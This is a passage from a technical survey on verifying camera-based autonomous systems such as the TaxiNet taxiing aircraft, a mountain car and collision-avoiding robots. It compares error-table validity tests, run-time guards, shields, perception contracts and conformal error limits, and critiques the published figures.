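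The published algorithm also omits intervals for readings that did not occur in training, although the Dirichlet belief gives every reading a positive rate. If the model treated those readings as impossible, every cell with one would score 0. The calculation here therefore includes intervals for them.

### Three numbers in one claim

If the test succeeds, Peper and colleagues make the same kind of nested claim as for the original environment, with a new outer number:

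Pr [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

The safety bound, 1 − β, is unchanged. The outer probability, 1 − γ, is the validity score, which is the degree of belief that the error rates in the new environment lie inside the old intervals.

The third number, the error level α of the old intervals, does not appear in the claim. The claim depends only on whether the new environment's rates are inside the intervals, however the engineer obtained those intervals, so α only sets their width. A smaller α gives wider intervals, which raises validity because they contain more of the belief, but lowers the safety bound because the model checker can use worse error rates. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their experiments.

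Another of the paper's worked cells has only four training images, two of which gave the same reading. (The paper gives that reading a frequency of 0.18 because it divides by the 11 possible readings instead of the four images.) The interval for the reading's rate is 2–98%, so wide that almost any environment would pass on that reading, but the bound must then hold for a rate of 98%.

Collecting more data in the original environment narrows the interval, which can lower the validity score. With 39 cases in 100 images, the interval is 26–54%, and with 3,900 in 10,000, it is about 38–40%. A new environment with a rate of 45% fits the first interval but not the second, so a high validity score can simply reflect a lack of training data.

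The theorem also treats the outer probability as a frequency over possible data sets, but the method computes a belief from one data set and a prior, and a 95% belief isn't guaranteed to be correct for 95% of data sets.

### The waypoint task

The first experiment uses a simulated agent with no camera or neural network. The agent starts in one corner of a square with sides of 12 units and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in under 100 steps, without touching the barriers at the two far edges. It knows its own position exactly, but its estimate of the waypoint has random Gaussian error, which is larger when the agent is far away.

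Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 cells, each half a unit wide, and collected 200 estimates per cell. They created new environments by adding a constant offset to the estimates. They then collected 1,000 runs in each environment and computed its validity score.

| Offset | Runs that succeeded | Validity score |
|---|---|---|
| none (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
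| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 2.80 | 9.2% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

Six more offsets between 2.47 and 2.90 also scored 0, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 would perfectly separate the original environment from the shifted ones.

This is an easy test, though, because an offset of more than 2 units puts the point the agent aims for outside the circle it has to reach. Comparing the average error in the two environments would have revealed such an offset with far fewer runs.

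Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they could not label them conclusively. They counted an environment as different only if the 99% confidence interval for its success rate lay entirely outside the model's range of safety probabilities, 0.5837 to 1. An environment in which the agent succeeded in 80% of runs would not count as different, even though failures had risen from almost none to one run in five. Engineers most need a test in such cases, and the paper gives no scores for them.

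The lower end of that range is itself uncertain, because the paper gives several safety bounds for half-unit cells:

| Setting | Lower bound on safety |
|---|---|
| start at (0, 0), α = 0.05 | 0.6909 |
| start at (7.5, 7.5), α = 0.05 | 0.8430 |
| comparison with shifted environments, start and α not stated | 0.5837 |
| comparison of cell sizes, α = 0.05, start not stated | 0.9998 |

The runs don't contradict any of these bounds, because the agent always succeeded in the original environment. But the bounds allow failure rates from 0.02% to 42%, and a different starting point is unlikely to explain that whole range. If the lower end had been 0.9998, even an environment with a 98% success rate would have counted as different, and many of the excluded offsets could have stayed in the experiment.

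The safety bound also changes oddly with cell size. It is 0.036 for cells one unit wide and 0.067 for cells of 0.8 units, but jumps to 0.695 at 0.75 units. A change of 0.05 units should not matter so much unless the result depends on how the cells line up with the edge of the target circle. Finer cells improve the bound but lower validity, from 0.464 for the widest cells to 0.406 for the narrowest.

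### The camera-based mountain car

The second experiment uses the car in the valley. Its position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and its speed from −0.07 to 0.07 per step. Peper and colleagues divided these ranges into 1,008 cells. A vision network estimates the position from a noisy grey image, and a second network, the controller, receives this estimate and the exact speed. The car must reach position 0.45 within 200 steps.

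They report a safety bound of 0.9991 for two starts, one at position 0.2 with speed 0.07 and the other at 0.3 with speed 0.06. In both, the car starts close to the goal and is already moving towards it at or near top speed. In the standard version of this benchmark, the motor changes the speed by 0.001 per step and gravity by at most 0.0025. Even with the motor in full reverse at every step, the car reaches the goal at 0.45 in four steps from the first start and three from the second. It succeeds whatever the vision network outputs, so the bound is no evidence that the method can verify a system that depends on its camera. The hard case is a start near the valley floor, where the car has to build up speed first.

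The validity test for this car used 50 runs with the same image noise as in training. It was not run in a shifted environment, so it is still unclear whether the test can recognise a real change in images. In the paper's example images, the network's position error rises from 0.25 at the training noise to 0.58 at five times that noise, which is larger than any error class in the model.

### One score for a thousand cells

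The nested claim requires the new error rates to lie inside the intervals in every cell. In the experiments, however, the system's score is the median of the cells' scores, so up to half of the cells can score lower. An error model for the taxiing aircraft could fail completely in seven of the 15 states, including all those near the taxiway's edge, and the median could still be high.

Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with few images get very low scores, as the worked cell shows. They mention the lowest score as a conservative alternative, but even that is too high for the theorem, because the beliefs about different cells are independent and the belief that all of them conform is therefore the product of their scores. Suppose the runs in the waypoint task visited only 100 of the 576 cells. With a median of 0.78, at least 50 of those cells score 0.78 or less, so the product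 is at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about one in 250,000. The unchanged environment would therefore fail the theorem's condition. The median may still be a useful warning signal, but an engineer can't use it as 1 − γ in the claim.

The old intervals have a similar problem, because their correction covers only one cell at a time. At α = 0.05, they could be wrong in up to 29 of the 576 waypoint cells on average. Scarbro and Mangal instead divide α among all pairs of states and readings, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 intervals for their version of the taxiing aircraft. For the mountain car, covering every cell would make the intervals roughly 1.6 times as wide, which would raise the validity scores and lower the safety bound again.

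A few non-conforming states can cause an accident. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used an error model learned from data to correct a simulated car's perception in varied weather. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios where the uncorrected car was unsafe. They suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because the network's actual errors did not fit the learned model.

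Peper and colleagues plan to concentrate future validation on the states a system is most likely to visit. This would make better use of the images, but the far left of the taxiway is rarely visited and dangerous, so the choice of states should also depend on how much each affects the safety bound.

### When the new environment is safer

Error rates can also fall below the old intervals. In the three-state chain from the first section, if the network misreads a share *q* of the images at the side, the chance of leaving the taxiway within four steps is 0.281*q* − 0.01*q*². This stays below 5% as long as *q* is at most 17.9%.

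Suppose the network misread 150 of 1,000 such images at the first airport. The 95% interval for *q* is 12.8–17.4%, and the worst case gives a risk of 4.9%, so the system passes. At the second airport the network misreads only 50 of 1,000. The new rate is far outside the old interval and the validity score is 0, although the risk has fallen to 1.4%.

*Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2020) describes a test without this fault. The test first finds all the parameter values for which the system meets its requirement, then adds up the belief over those values. In the example, nearly 100% of the belief about *q* is below 17.9%, so the second airport passes. The set of acceptable values is hard to find when a model has hundreds of cells, each with several unknown rates.

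A simpler option is to build new intervals from the new data and run the model checker again. For the waypoint task, building the model took about two minutes and checking it took about 15 seconds. The new bound then applies to the new environment, whether perception is better or worse there. Testing the old intervals saves few images, since getting a high score in the example cell took about as many new images as old ones. The test may be most useful for diagnosis, because the scores of well-sampled cells show where perception has changed.

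### Getting by with fewer labels

All of these checks need the true state for each new image. A simulator provides it automatically, but on a real taxiway someone has to measure the aircraft's position by other means.

Medical statisticians have a method for judging tests when nobody knows the true diagnosis, and *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) applies it to the status reports of a production driver-assistance system. The idea is to infer the accuracy of several imperfect signals from how often they agree. In the simplest case, three sensors each answer a yes-or-no question, make independent errors, and are equally reliable for both answers. If sensors *i* and *j* are correct with probabilities *r*i and *r*j, then

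2 · (share of cases in which they agree) − 1 = (2*r*i − 1)(2*r*j − 1).

Three sensors form three pairs, and the pairs' agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees in 82% of cases, each sensor is correct in 90%. This calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Fog that blinds both a camera and a laser makes them agree more often, so the calculation overestimates their accuracy. Extensions of the method allow for dependent errors, but need further assumptions to give a unique answer.

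Unlabelled images can reveal some changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when the images look different. But if someone knocks the aircraft's camera slightly sideways, the images still look like ordinary pictures of a taxiway, and the error can be found only by comparing the readings with the aircraft's true position.

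*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how hard it is to handle such hidden changes in systems that can decline to answer. When the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs doesn't, comparing old and new inputs doesn't show how to correct for the change. Restoring precision with fresh labels after a 5% shift of this kind roughly halved the share of cases the system answered. Monitoring detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

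Conformal error limits, an alternative to error tables, have the same weakness. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of all the runs carries no information. This assumption fails if the environment changes between the recorded runs and the new ones.

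*When Environments Shift* (2026) covers shifts that depend on something a vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how the surroundings behave at different densities. During operation, the planner observes the current density, uses the model to generate artificial data for it, and computes new safety margins from those data. A similar system for cameras could generate images for the current level of fog. It would need no new labels, but it would fail if the generated images were unrealistic or if something other than the fog had changed.

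Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, bound how much a controller's performance can worsen as the environment moves away from the one used in training. They measure this shift by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The bound also depends on how strongly the control loop amplifies disturbances. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the environment shifts, whereas the interval test gives no guarantee once the rates leave the intervals. Their practical method is for linear systems, and an engineer still needs a way to know how far the new environment is from the old one.

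## Rejecting doubtful images and designing controllers for known error rates

If the computed risk is too high, an engineer can retrain the network. The engineer can also keep the system from acting on images that the network has probably misread, or use a controller designed around the network's known errors. With an error table, the engineer can calculate how much either change would help before building it.

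### A guard based on neuron values

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time guard to TaxiNet that checks each image during operation and rejects readings likely to be wrong. They couldn't use a ready-made guard, partly because TaxiNet outputs measurements instead of classes and partly because they had no access to its training data. Instead, they used Prophecy, a tool that searches for telltale patterns in the values of a network's neurons.

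The researchers ran TaxiNet on 5,554 labelled images and recorded the values of the 160 neurons in its three dense layers. An image counted as misread if the estimated position was wrong by more than 1 metre or the estimated heading by more than 5 degrees. A decision-tree algorithm then searched for combinations of neuron values that occurred only in misread images.

One of the resulting rules has eight conditions on seven neurons. The first requires neuron 85 of the first dense layer to have a value of at most −0.998. Neurons of this type can't go below −1, so a neuron that meets this condition is practically off. Of the 5,554 images, 755 met all eight conditions, and TaxiNet had misread all 755.

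Păsăreanu and colleagues kept only the rules that covered many images. The guard rejects any image that meets all the conditions of one of these rules, and the camera then takes another. After *M* rejections in a row (10 in the published model), the system aborts, for instance by entering a fail-safe state.

### The guarded model

In PRISM, the guard is one extra command that comes before perception, with a counter *i* for the rejections:

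`if the next job is the check and i < 10: 0.821 → accept the image and reset i, 0.179 → reject it and add 1 to i`

The 0.821 comes from the test set, where the guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images. Because the controller now receives readings only from accepted images, Păsăreanu and colleagues also recalculated the error tables from those 9,125.

| True state | Correct, all images | Correct, accepted images | Share accepted |
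|---|---|---|---|
| far left | 25.4% | 30.3% | 83% |
| slightly left | 36.8% | 43.9% | 81% |
| centred | 84.2% | 90.9% | about 79% |
| slightly right | 65.8% | 62.8% | 88% |
| far right | 35.6% | 42.2% | 82% |
| **all positions** | 62.4% | 65.8% | 82% |
| pointing left | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95% |
| pointing straight | 67.5% | 72.7% | 79% |
| pointing right | 51.6% | 63.2% | 81% |
| **all headings** | 70.0% | 76.0% | 82% |

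(The paper's counts for centred aircraft don't add up, so the share accepted there is approximate.)

The guard helps most with the error that did the most damage in the unguarded chain, which was reading a right heading as left. TaxiNet made this error on 211 images, and the guard rejected 135 of them. The guard rejected only 9 of the 1,017 images in which TaxiNet read a right heading correctly. It lowered the rate of this error from 10.7% to 4.8%.

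The failure curves that Păsăreanu and colleagues plot are lower with the guard. Repeating the earlier hand calculation with the new tables gives these probabilities of either kind of failure, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight:

| Decisions | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 16% | 8% |
| 29 | about 46% | about 27% |

So the guard halves the risk over nine decisions, although it raises the accuracy figures by only three to six percentage points.

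### Weak points of the guard

Accuracy fell in one position class, "slightly right". The guard rejected 407 images there, but TaxiNet had put the aircraft in the correct position class in 353 of them. This is probably because the rules predict misreadings, while the controller uses only the classes. A position error of 1.2 metres counts as a misreading, but it often leaves the reading in the correct class, which is 3.2 metres wide. A large enough heading error also counts as a misreading, even when the position is right. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that the rules could predict class errors instead, which seems better for this controller.

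The guard also accepts many images that TaxiNet misreads. On the accepted images, TaxiNet's average errors are still 1.07 metres and 6.4 degrees, both above the limits that define a misreading.

A rule that is perfect on the images used to find it may be much worse on others, so the choice of test images matters. According to the paper's appendix, the 5,554 images used to find the rules were separate from the 11,108 used to test them. The first number is exactly half the second, which may be a coincidence. If the sets did overlap, or came from the same few recordings, the gains in the table would be too high.

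The model uses a pass rate of 0.821 in every state, although the measured rates range from 79% for straight headings to 95% for left ones. This simplification hardly changes the failure probability, because a repeated reading takes no time in the model and the guard almost always accepts one eventually. It does change the probability of aborting on each decision, which is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, with the single rate and about 2 in 10 million with the rate for straight headings.

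Both numbers are far too low if rejections persist. The ten images show the same piece of taxiway in the same light, but the model treats their results as independent. If *r* is the chance that an image is rejected when the previous one was, the probability of aborting is 0.179 × *r*⁹ per decision, which is 0.03% for *r* = 50%, 7% for 90% and 18% for 100%. If glare causes the rejections, the aircraft will probably have to stop. That may well be the right outcome, but the model predicts that it will be rare.

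The safety gain depends on the same assumption. TaxiNet classifies heading correctly in 76% of accepted images but only 42% of rejected ones. In the model, an image accepted on the second attempt is as reliable as any other accepted image. But if the second image is nearly identical to the first, a tiny change may have led the guard to accept it without changing TaxiNet's output. If that always happened, heading accuracy would be 70%, the same as without the guard.

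Repeated readings also take time on a real taxiway. At ten images per second, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second travels 5 metres while it collects ten images.

### Choosing a controller that expects errors

The guard throws a doubtful reading away, but a controller could instead use it more cautiously. Calinescu and colleagues designed DeepDECS, the controller-design method mentioned in the first section, to do this. It has three stages:

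1. Run one or more checks on every labelled input, and make a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results. With *n* checks there are 2ⁿ matrices.
2. Put the resulting probabilities into a Markov chain of the whole system, and leave the controller's choices open as unknown parameters.
3. Search for parameter values that meet the requirements, using a probabilistic model checker to evaluate each candidate.

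For the second stage, the probability that an input of true class *k* gives output *k̂* and check result *v* is

*p*(*k*, *k̂*, *v*) = C*v*[*k*, *k̂*] / (number of test inputs of class *k*).

Their first case study is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving agent. At each waypoint, a small network uses five numbers, such as the other agent's distance and speed, to predict whether the two are on a collision course. The controller then decides whether to go or wait. At least 90% of journeys must be free of collisions, and within that limit the robot should be safe and fast.

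They used two checks. An input passes the first if the network's confidence is at least 80% after a correction that makes it more realistic. It passes the second if no small change to the input would change the output. The table uses their 49,000 test cases for the confidence check, and its last column also uses their estimate that 25% of encounters are on a collision course.

| Output | Confidence check | Frequency on a collision course | Frequency otherwise | Chance of a collision course |
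|---|---|---|---|---|
| "collision" | passed | 41% | 3% | 82% |
| "collision" | failed | 50% | 19% | 46% |
| "clear" | failed | 6% | 20% | 10% |
| "clear" | passed | 3% | 58% | 2% |

(The paper's worked example divides by the row totals of each matrix separately, which gives probabilities that add up to 2 for each class. The formula above avoids this.)

Without the check, a "collision" output would mean a 57% chance of a collision course, regardless of the network's confidence. The check lets the controller always wait after a confident "collision" and sometimes risk going ahead after a doubtful one.

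The benefit is easy to work out from the model's other numbers. Another agent is nearby 80% of the time, the trip takes 9.95 seconds, each wait adds 5 seconds, and a collision adds 2.57. To avoid collisions in exactly 90% of journeys, a controller without the check has to wait after 67% of "collision" outputs, and the average journey takes 11.5 seconds. A controller with the check waits after every confident "collision" and 36% of doubtful ones, which takes 11.3 seconds. With perfect perception it would be 10.8. The check therefore recovers about a third of the time lost to perception errors. (The model draws a new situation after every wait, as if the other agent's earlier course didn't matter.)

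Calinescu and colleagues varied each parameter from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With one check there are four parameters, which gives 14,641 candidates. They discarded those that broke the 90% limit and, of the rest, kept the ones that no other candidate beat on both safety and speed. The search took less than an hour on a laptop.

The second case study is a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from data such as eye movement and heart rate, recorded in a driving simulator. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, sound and vibration alerts, and has to limit the risk and the nuisance to the driver over 45 minutes. There were too many candidate controllers to try them all, so the search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates so far, and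 ran for five hours on five processors.

In both studies, controllers were clearly better with one check than with none, but adding a second check helped little. The confidence check was much more useful for the driver, while the check on small changes was slightly better for the robot. The checks took 0.2 to 110 milliseconds per input.

For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the networks were always right. In the robot study, only two of these controllers met the 90% limit according to the model that produced them, and their actual results differed from the predictions. In the driver study, none was predicted to meet the limits.

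The DeepDECS paper also proves that adding a check can't make the best available controller worse. The controller can always ignore the check's result, and even a check that is always wrong is useful once the error table shows that it is always wrong. However, the proof assumes exact probabilities. With a finite test set, each added check splits the data further, leaving fewer inputs to estimate each error table, and a search over thousands of candidate controllers tends to pick some that look good only because of sampling error. DeepDECS uses point estimates, so an engineer should recompute the chosen controller's risk on a second test set before relying on it.

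Neither network in these studies takes camera images, and the guarantees hold only for conditions like those in the test data. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to changing surroundings by updating the network, measuring its errors again and computing a new controller while the system is in use.

### Using earlier readings as well

A DeepDECS controller responds to the latest network output and its check results. It doesn't use earlier readings, although they also contain information about the true state. For example, if an aircraft was on the centre-line a moment ago and went straight, a reading of "far left" is probably wrong.

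A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model for using this information. It consists of states, actions, the probability T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, a set of possible readings, and the probability of each reading in each state. The last part is the error model α. The controller knows these probabilities but gets only the readings, so it keeps a belief *b*, which gives the probability of each true state in light of everything so far. After action *a* and reading *ŝ*, the new belief is

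*b′*(*s′*) = α(*s′*, *ŝ*) · Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) / *N*, summing over all states *s*,

where *N* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An engineer knows α only to within confidence intervals, and different values inside them lead to different beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep a set of beliefs that covers all the possibilities, and use it in a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions before the system carries them out. The shield works as follows:

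1. Before operation, list the actions that are safe in each true state.
2. After each action and reading, update the set of beliefs. For every state, compute the lowest and highest probability that any belief in the old set, combined with any error rates inside the intervals, could give it.
3. For each action, find the belief in the set under which the action is least likely to be on the safe list for the true state.
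4. Allow the action if that probability is at least a threshold *τ*. If the controller proposes a blocked action, carry out a random allowed one instead.

The exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to store after a few steps, because the number of corners can grow exponentially. Upper and lower limits on each state's probability take little memory, but they include some beliefs that the data rule out. These extra beliefs make the shield stricter than necessary, but never too lenient.

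Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states that don't change. The current beliefs put between 40% and 60% on state 1. The reading that arrives has a probability of 70–90% in state 1 and 20–40% in state 2. The lowest new probability of state 1 combines the least favourable values:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%.

The highest is 87%. An action that is safe only in state 1 passes a threshold of 50% but not one of 60%. A shield that used only the midpoint of each range would give state 1 a probability of 73% and allow the action at both thresholds.

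### What the shield guarantees

Let *g* be the lowest probability that an action on the safe list keeps the system in its safe states for one more step. If the system starts in a safe state and takes only allowed actions, then

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs (no failure in *H* steps) ≥ (*τg*)^*H* ] ≥ 95%,

when the intervals cover the whole error table with 95% confidence. The error rates may change from step to step, as long as they stay inside the intervals.

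In the taxiing test, *g* is 1 and *H* is 20. A threshold of 0.95 then guarantees only that 36% of runs avoid failure, and a threshold of 0.90 guarantees 12%. In simulation, 66% of runs avoided failure with the 0.95 threshold and 75% with the 0.90 threshold. Guaranteeing 99% would require a threshold of 0.9995, and a shield that strict might allow hardly anything.

The guarantee also does not cover runs in which the shield blocks every action. Scarbro and Mangal call these runs "stuck" and report them separately from failures. Stopping may be acceptable for a taxiing aircraft, but the model does not include a stop action.

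### Results against simpler shields

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on the taxiing aircraft, using a controller trained by trial and error, and compared it with four other shields. The first keeps a sample of 500 beliefs instead of limits that cover them all. The second keeps a single belief based on point estimates, and the third uses only the latest reading. The fourth, from earlier work by Carr and colleagues, tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are. The table gives each shield's results in 200 runs of 20 steps. For shields with a threshold, it shows the results at the threshold with the fewest failures. The simulator drew the error rates at random from inside the intervals.

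| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| limits on all beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| sample of beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| possible states only | 9% | 91% | 0% |

The last two are useless here because they stop almost every run. Remembering earlier readings clearly helps, but the advantage of a set of beliefs over a single one is less certain. The new shield failed in 25.5% of runs at a threshold of 0.90 but in 34% at the stricter 0.95, so some of its lead probably comes from picking the best of nine thresholds. With a slightly lower threshold, the single-belief shield completed 63% of runs, failed in 36% and got stuck in only 1%.

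A second experiment used error rates chosen to cause as many failures as possible and varied the width of the intervals. At their best settings, the new shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%. The simpler single-belief shield looks like the better choice for most purposes in this experiment.

The tables include no runs without a shield, so they don't show how much any of these methods helps the controller. The hand-written controller in the earlier Markov chain offers a rough comparison. Starting centred and straight, it fails in about 34% of 20-decision runs with no shield and in about 19% with the neuron-value guard. This suggests that a well-chosen simple controller can matter as much as an elaborate shield, but it doesn't prove that the guard is better, because the two set-ups use different controllers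 and choose error rates differently.

The new shield did better in a grid world with 50 states and only three possible readings. It cut failures to 5.5%, compared with 16% for the single belief, but 80.5% of runs got stuck. It was too slow to run on two other problems, with 82 and 344 states. Even with the taxiing aircraft's 16 states, including failure, each decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with about 0.01 milliseconds for the single belief.

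The run-time monitor by Skurka and colleagues raises an alarm when its risk estimate exceeds a limit, and leaves the choice of action to the rest of the system. They prove that the estimate is never below the best possible estimate from the same readings, provided the system's true probabilities lie inside the learned intervals. The time to compute it grows only polynomially with the number of readings. An unnecessary alarm may be less disruptive than a blocked action, but the system then needs a safe response to every alarm.

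## Bounding the error instead of modelling its distribution

An error table assigns a probability to every misreading, and the computed risk is only as accurate as those probabilities. The main alternative uses no probabilities. The engineer specifies which estimates are acceptable in each true state and proves that the vehicle stays safe whichever acceptable estimates the network returns.

Write M(*s*) for the set of acceptable estimates in state *s*. In the simplest case, it contains every estimate within some distance η of the truth. Miao and colleagues give the two conditions that have to hold:

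- **Correctness:** every estimate in M(*s*) leads to an action that keeps the vehicle safe.
- **Conformance:** the network's estimate always lies in M(*s*).

Correctness involves only the controller and the vehicle, so ordinary verification tools can prove it. Conformance involves the camera and the network, so for a real system the evidence has to come from data. (Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, bound the images themselves instead, but only for scenes whose parts rotate and shift in known ways.)

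### Perception contracts

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) constructs such sets for a simulated electric car that follows a lane. It divides the state space into parts. In each part, a regression on labelled images gives the network's typical estimate, including any bias. An optimiser then finds the nearest estimate that would break the safety requirement, and M(*s*) is a ball around the typical estimate, just small enough to exclude the unsafe one.

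Correctness therefore holds by construction, and the remaining task is to measure how many of the network's real estimates fall inside the ball. In some parts of the state space, more than 90% did. That is still far from a safety guarantee, because a car takes many images. An earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), also warns against reading the percentage as a probability of safety, because the percentage depends on which states and surroundings the test images show.

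The match was poor even in some of the safest states, such as when the car was centred and aligned with the lane. This is probably because the 2021 version requires that the car's tracking error never grow from one step to the next, which leaves no room for a misreading when the error is already close to zero. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), who introduced the name "perception contract" in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, point out that a requirement to stay in the lane has the opposite effect. It permits larger perception errors in the middle of the lane than at its edge, so whether a network passes depends largely on which requirement is chosen.

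Later work put contracts to other uses. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) use them in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* to find the range of lighting and weather in which a vision-based system remains stable. Miao and colleagues apply a contract in reverse during operation, when the true state is unknown. Their software works out which states could have produced the current reading and has the controller act as if the system were in the riskiest one. In the scenarios that this correction made safe, trips took 2.8% longer on average.

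### What TaxiNet would have to get right

In their assumption-generation paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues start from an arbitrary network, rather than from a particular network's typical errors as a contract does. They let the readings in the taxiing model take any value at every step and use a model checker to find every sequence of readings that ends in a failure. Removing those sequences leaves the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network that keeps the aircraft safe. Any network that violates it can cause a failure.

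The smallest version of the model has three positions, with "centred" meaning within 2.7 metres of the line. One derived condition covers an aircraft that is right of the line and pointing right. The network must then return one of three pairs of readings:

- right of the line, pointing right
- right of the line, pointing straight
- centred, pointing right

All three pairs make the controller turn left, the only safe action in that state. The other six cause a failure immediately.

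The paper doesn't report how often TaxiNet meets the condition, but its appendix gives the error rates needed to work it out. TaxiNet reads the position as "right" in 60.2% of such cases and as "centred" in 39.8%. It reads a right heading as "right" in 51.6% and as "straight" in 37.7%. The probability of an acceptable pair is therefore

0.602 × (0.516 + 0.377) + 0.398 × 0.516 = 0.74.

The same calculation works for every state that the aircraft can reach:

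| True state | What the controller must do | Both readings correct | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| centred, straight | anything | 65% | 100% |
| centred, pointing left | not turn left | 92% | 99.8% |
| centred, pointing right | not turn right | 50% | 90% |
| left, straight | not turn left | 22% | 99% |
| left, pointing left | turn right | 31% | 97% |
| right, straight | not turn right | 41% | 88% |
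| right, pointing right | turn left | 31% | 74% |

(These figures multiply separate tables for position and heading, so they are rough.)

TaxiNet gets both readings right equally often in the two states where only one action is safe, but it meets the condition far more often in the state on the left. Boeing uses the derived conditions to help write requirements for its network, and Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that training could accept any reading that satisfies those conditions.

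### A monitor that doesn't need the true state

TaxiNet doesn't meet the conditions every time, so the aircraft isn't proven safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derive a version of the assumption that involves only the network's outputs. A monitor can check this version during operation and stop the aircraft before a fatal sequence is complete. In the model, the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far, whatever the network outputs.

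The monitor never learns the aircraft's true position directly, but works it out from a known starting position and the controller's commands. We can infer this from its size. It has 7 states when the model has 9 combinations of position and heading, and 301 when the model has 303. In each case two combinations are unreachable, because an aircraft that has just moved right can't be at the far left, and vice versa, so the monitor has one state for each combination the aircraft can reach. The tracking is exact in the model because every command has exactly the intended effect. On a real taxiway, the tracked position would gradually drift away from the true one, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

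The other drawback is that the monitor stops the aircraft. In the model, it does so exactly when the next move would otherwise be a failure, so the probability of a stop equals the probability of failure without the monitor. With the error rates above, an aircraft that starts centred and straight stops within two decisions in about 8% of runs and within ten in about half. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as runs get longer, though much more slowly for a more accurate network.

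### Error limits from recorded runs

Conformal prediction is a way to get a limit η from data with a stated probability of holding. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs and notes one number for each, such as the largest perception error in the run. If the next run comes from the same source, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the recorded numbers. In general, with *N* recorded numbers and a permitted failure rate α, the limit is the number in place

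⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that place is beyond *N*, there are too few runs and the limit is infinite.

The calculation works for any error distribution, provided the runs are exchangeable (their order carries no information). Independent runs under unchanged conditions satisfy this. Errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because each run contributes a single number. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) makes the same point, and also states that the recorded and future runs must come from the same closed loop. A new controller therefore needs new runs, whereas an error table can usually be reused.

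A single limit for all states has to cover the worst of them, which is why *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, published in December 2025, sets one for each region. Geng, Waite and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Record many runs of the complete system, along with the true states.
2. Cut the state space into box-shaped regions.
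3. For each run, find the largest error in every region that it visits.
4. Give each region a share of the permitted failure rate α, and compute its limit from those largest errors.

By the union bound, a new run then stays within the limits everywhere with probability at least 1 − α. Splitting α among a few regions requires far fewer recorded runs than splitting it among time steps. For a 90-step run at 95%, finite limits would require at least 1,799 recorded runs if each step had its own limit, but only 139 if α were split equally among seven regions.

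A genetic algorithm chooses the regions to keep the limits small, giving most weight to the states that the system visits often or early in a run. Early errors matter more because any uncertainty they add carries over to all later steps. Geng and colleagues use separate runs for choosing the regions and for computing the limits. If they used the same runs for both, the algorithm could pick regions where the errors happened to be small, and the limits would be too low.

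### From limits to a proof

The verifier then uses these limits in the reachability analysis described in the first section, including every estimate within η of the true value at each step. If the set of possible states overlaps two regions, the verifier splits it and computes each part's future states separately, using that region's limit. The number of branches can grow exponentially, so Geng and colleagues merge similar ones into a larger set that encloses them.

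A vehicle can leave the computed sets only if some error exceeds its limit, which happens in at most a fraction α of runs. The 95% therefore applies to the whole run, however many steps it has. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, at least 95% of runs are safe.

They tested this on two simulated systems, running each 4,000 times, and compared it with an earlier method that sets a limit for each time step.

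| System | Limits set by | Total size of the sets | Computing time | Test runs within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain car | 7 regions | 4.36 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| mountain car | time step | 5.51 | 48 hours | 94.2% |
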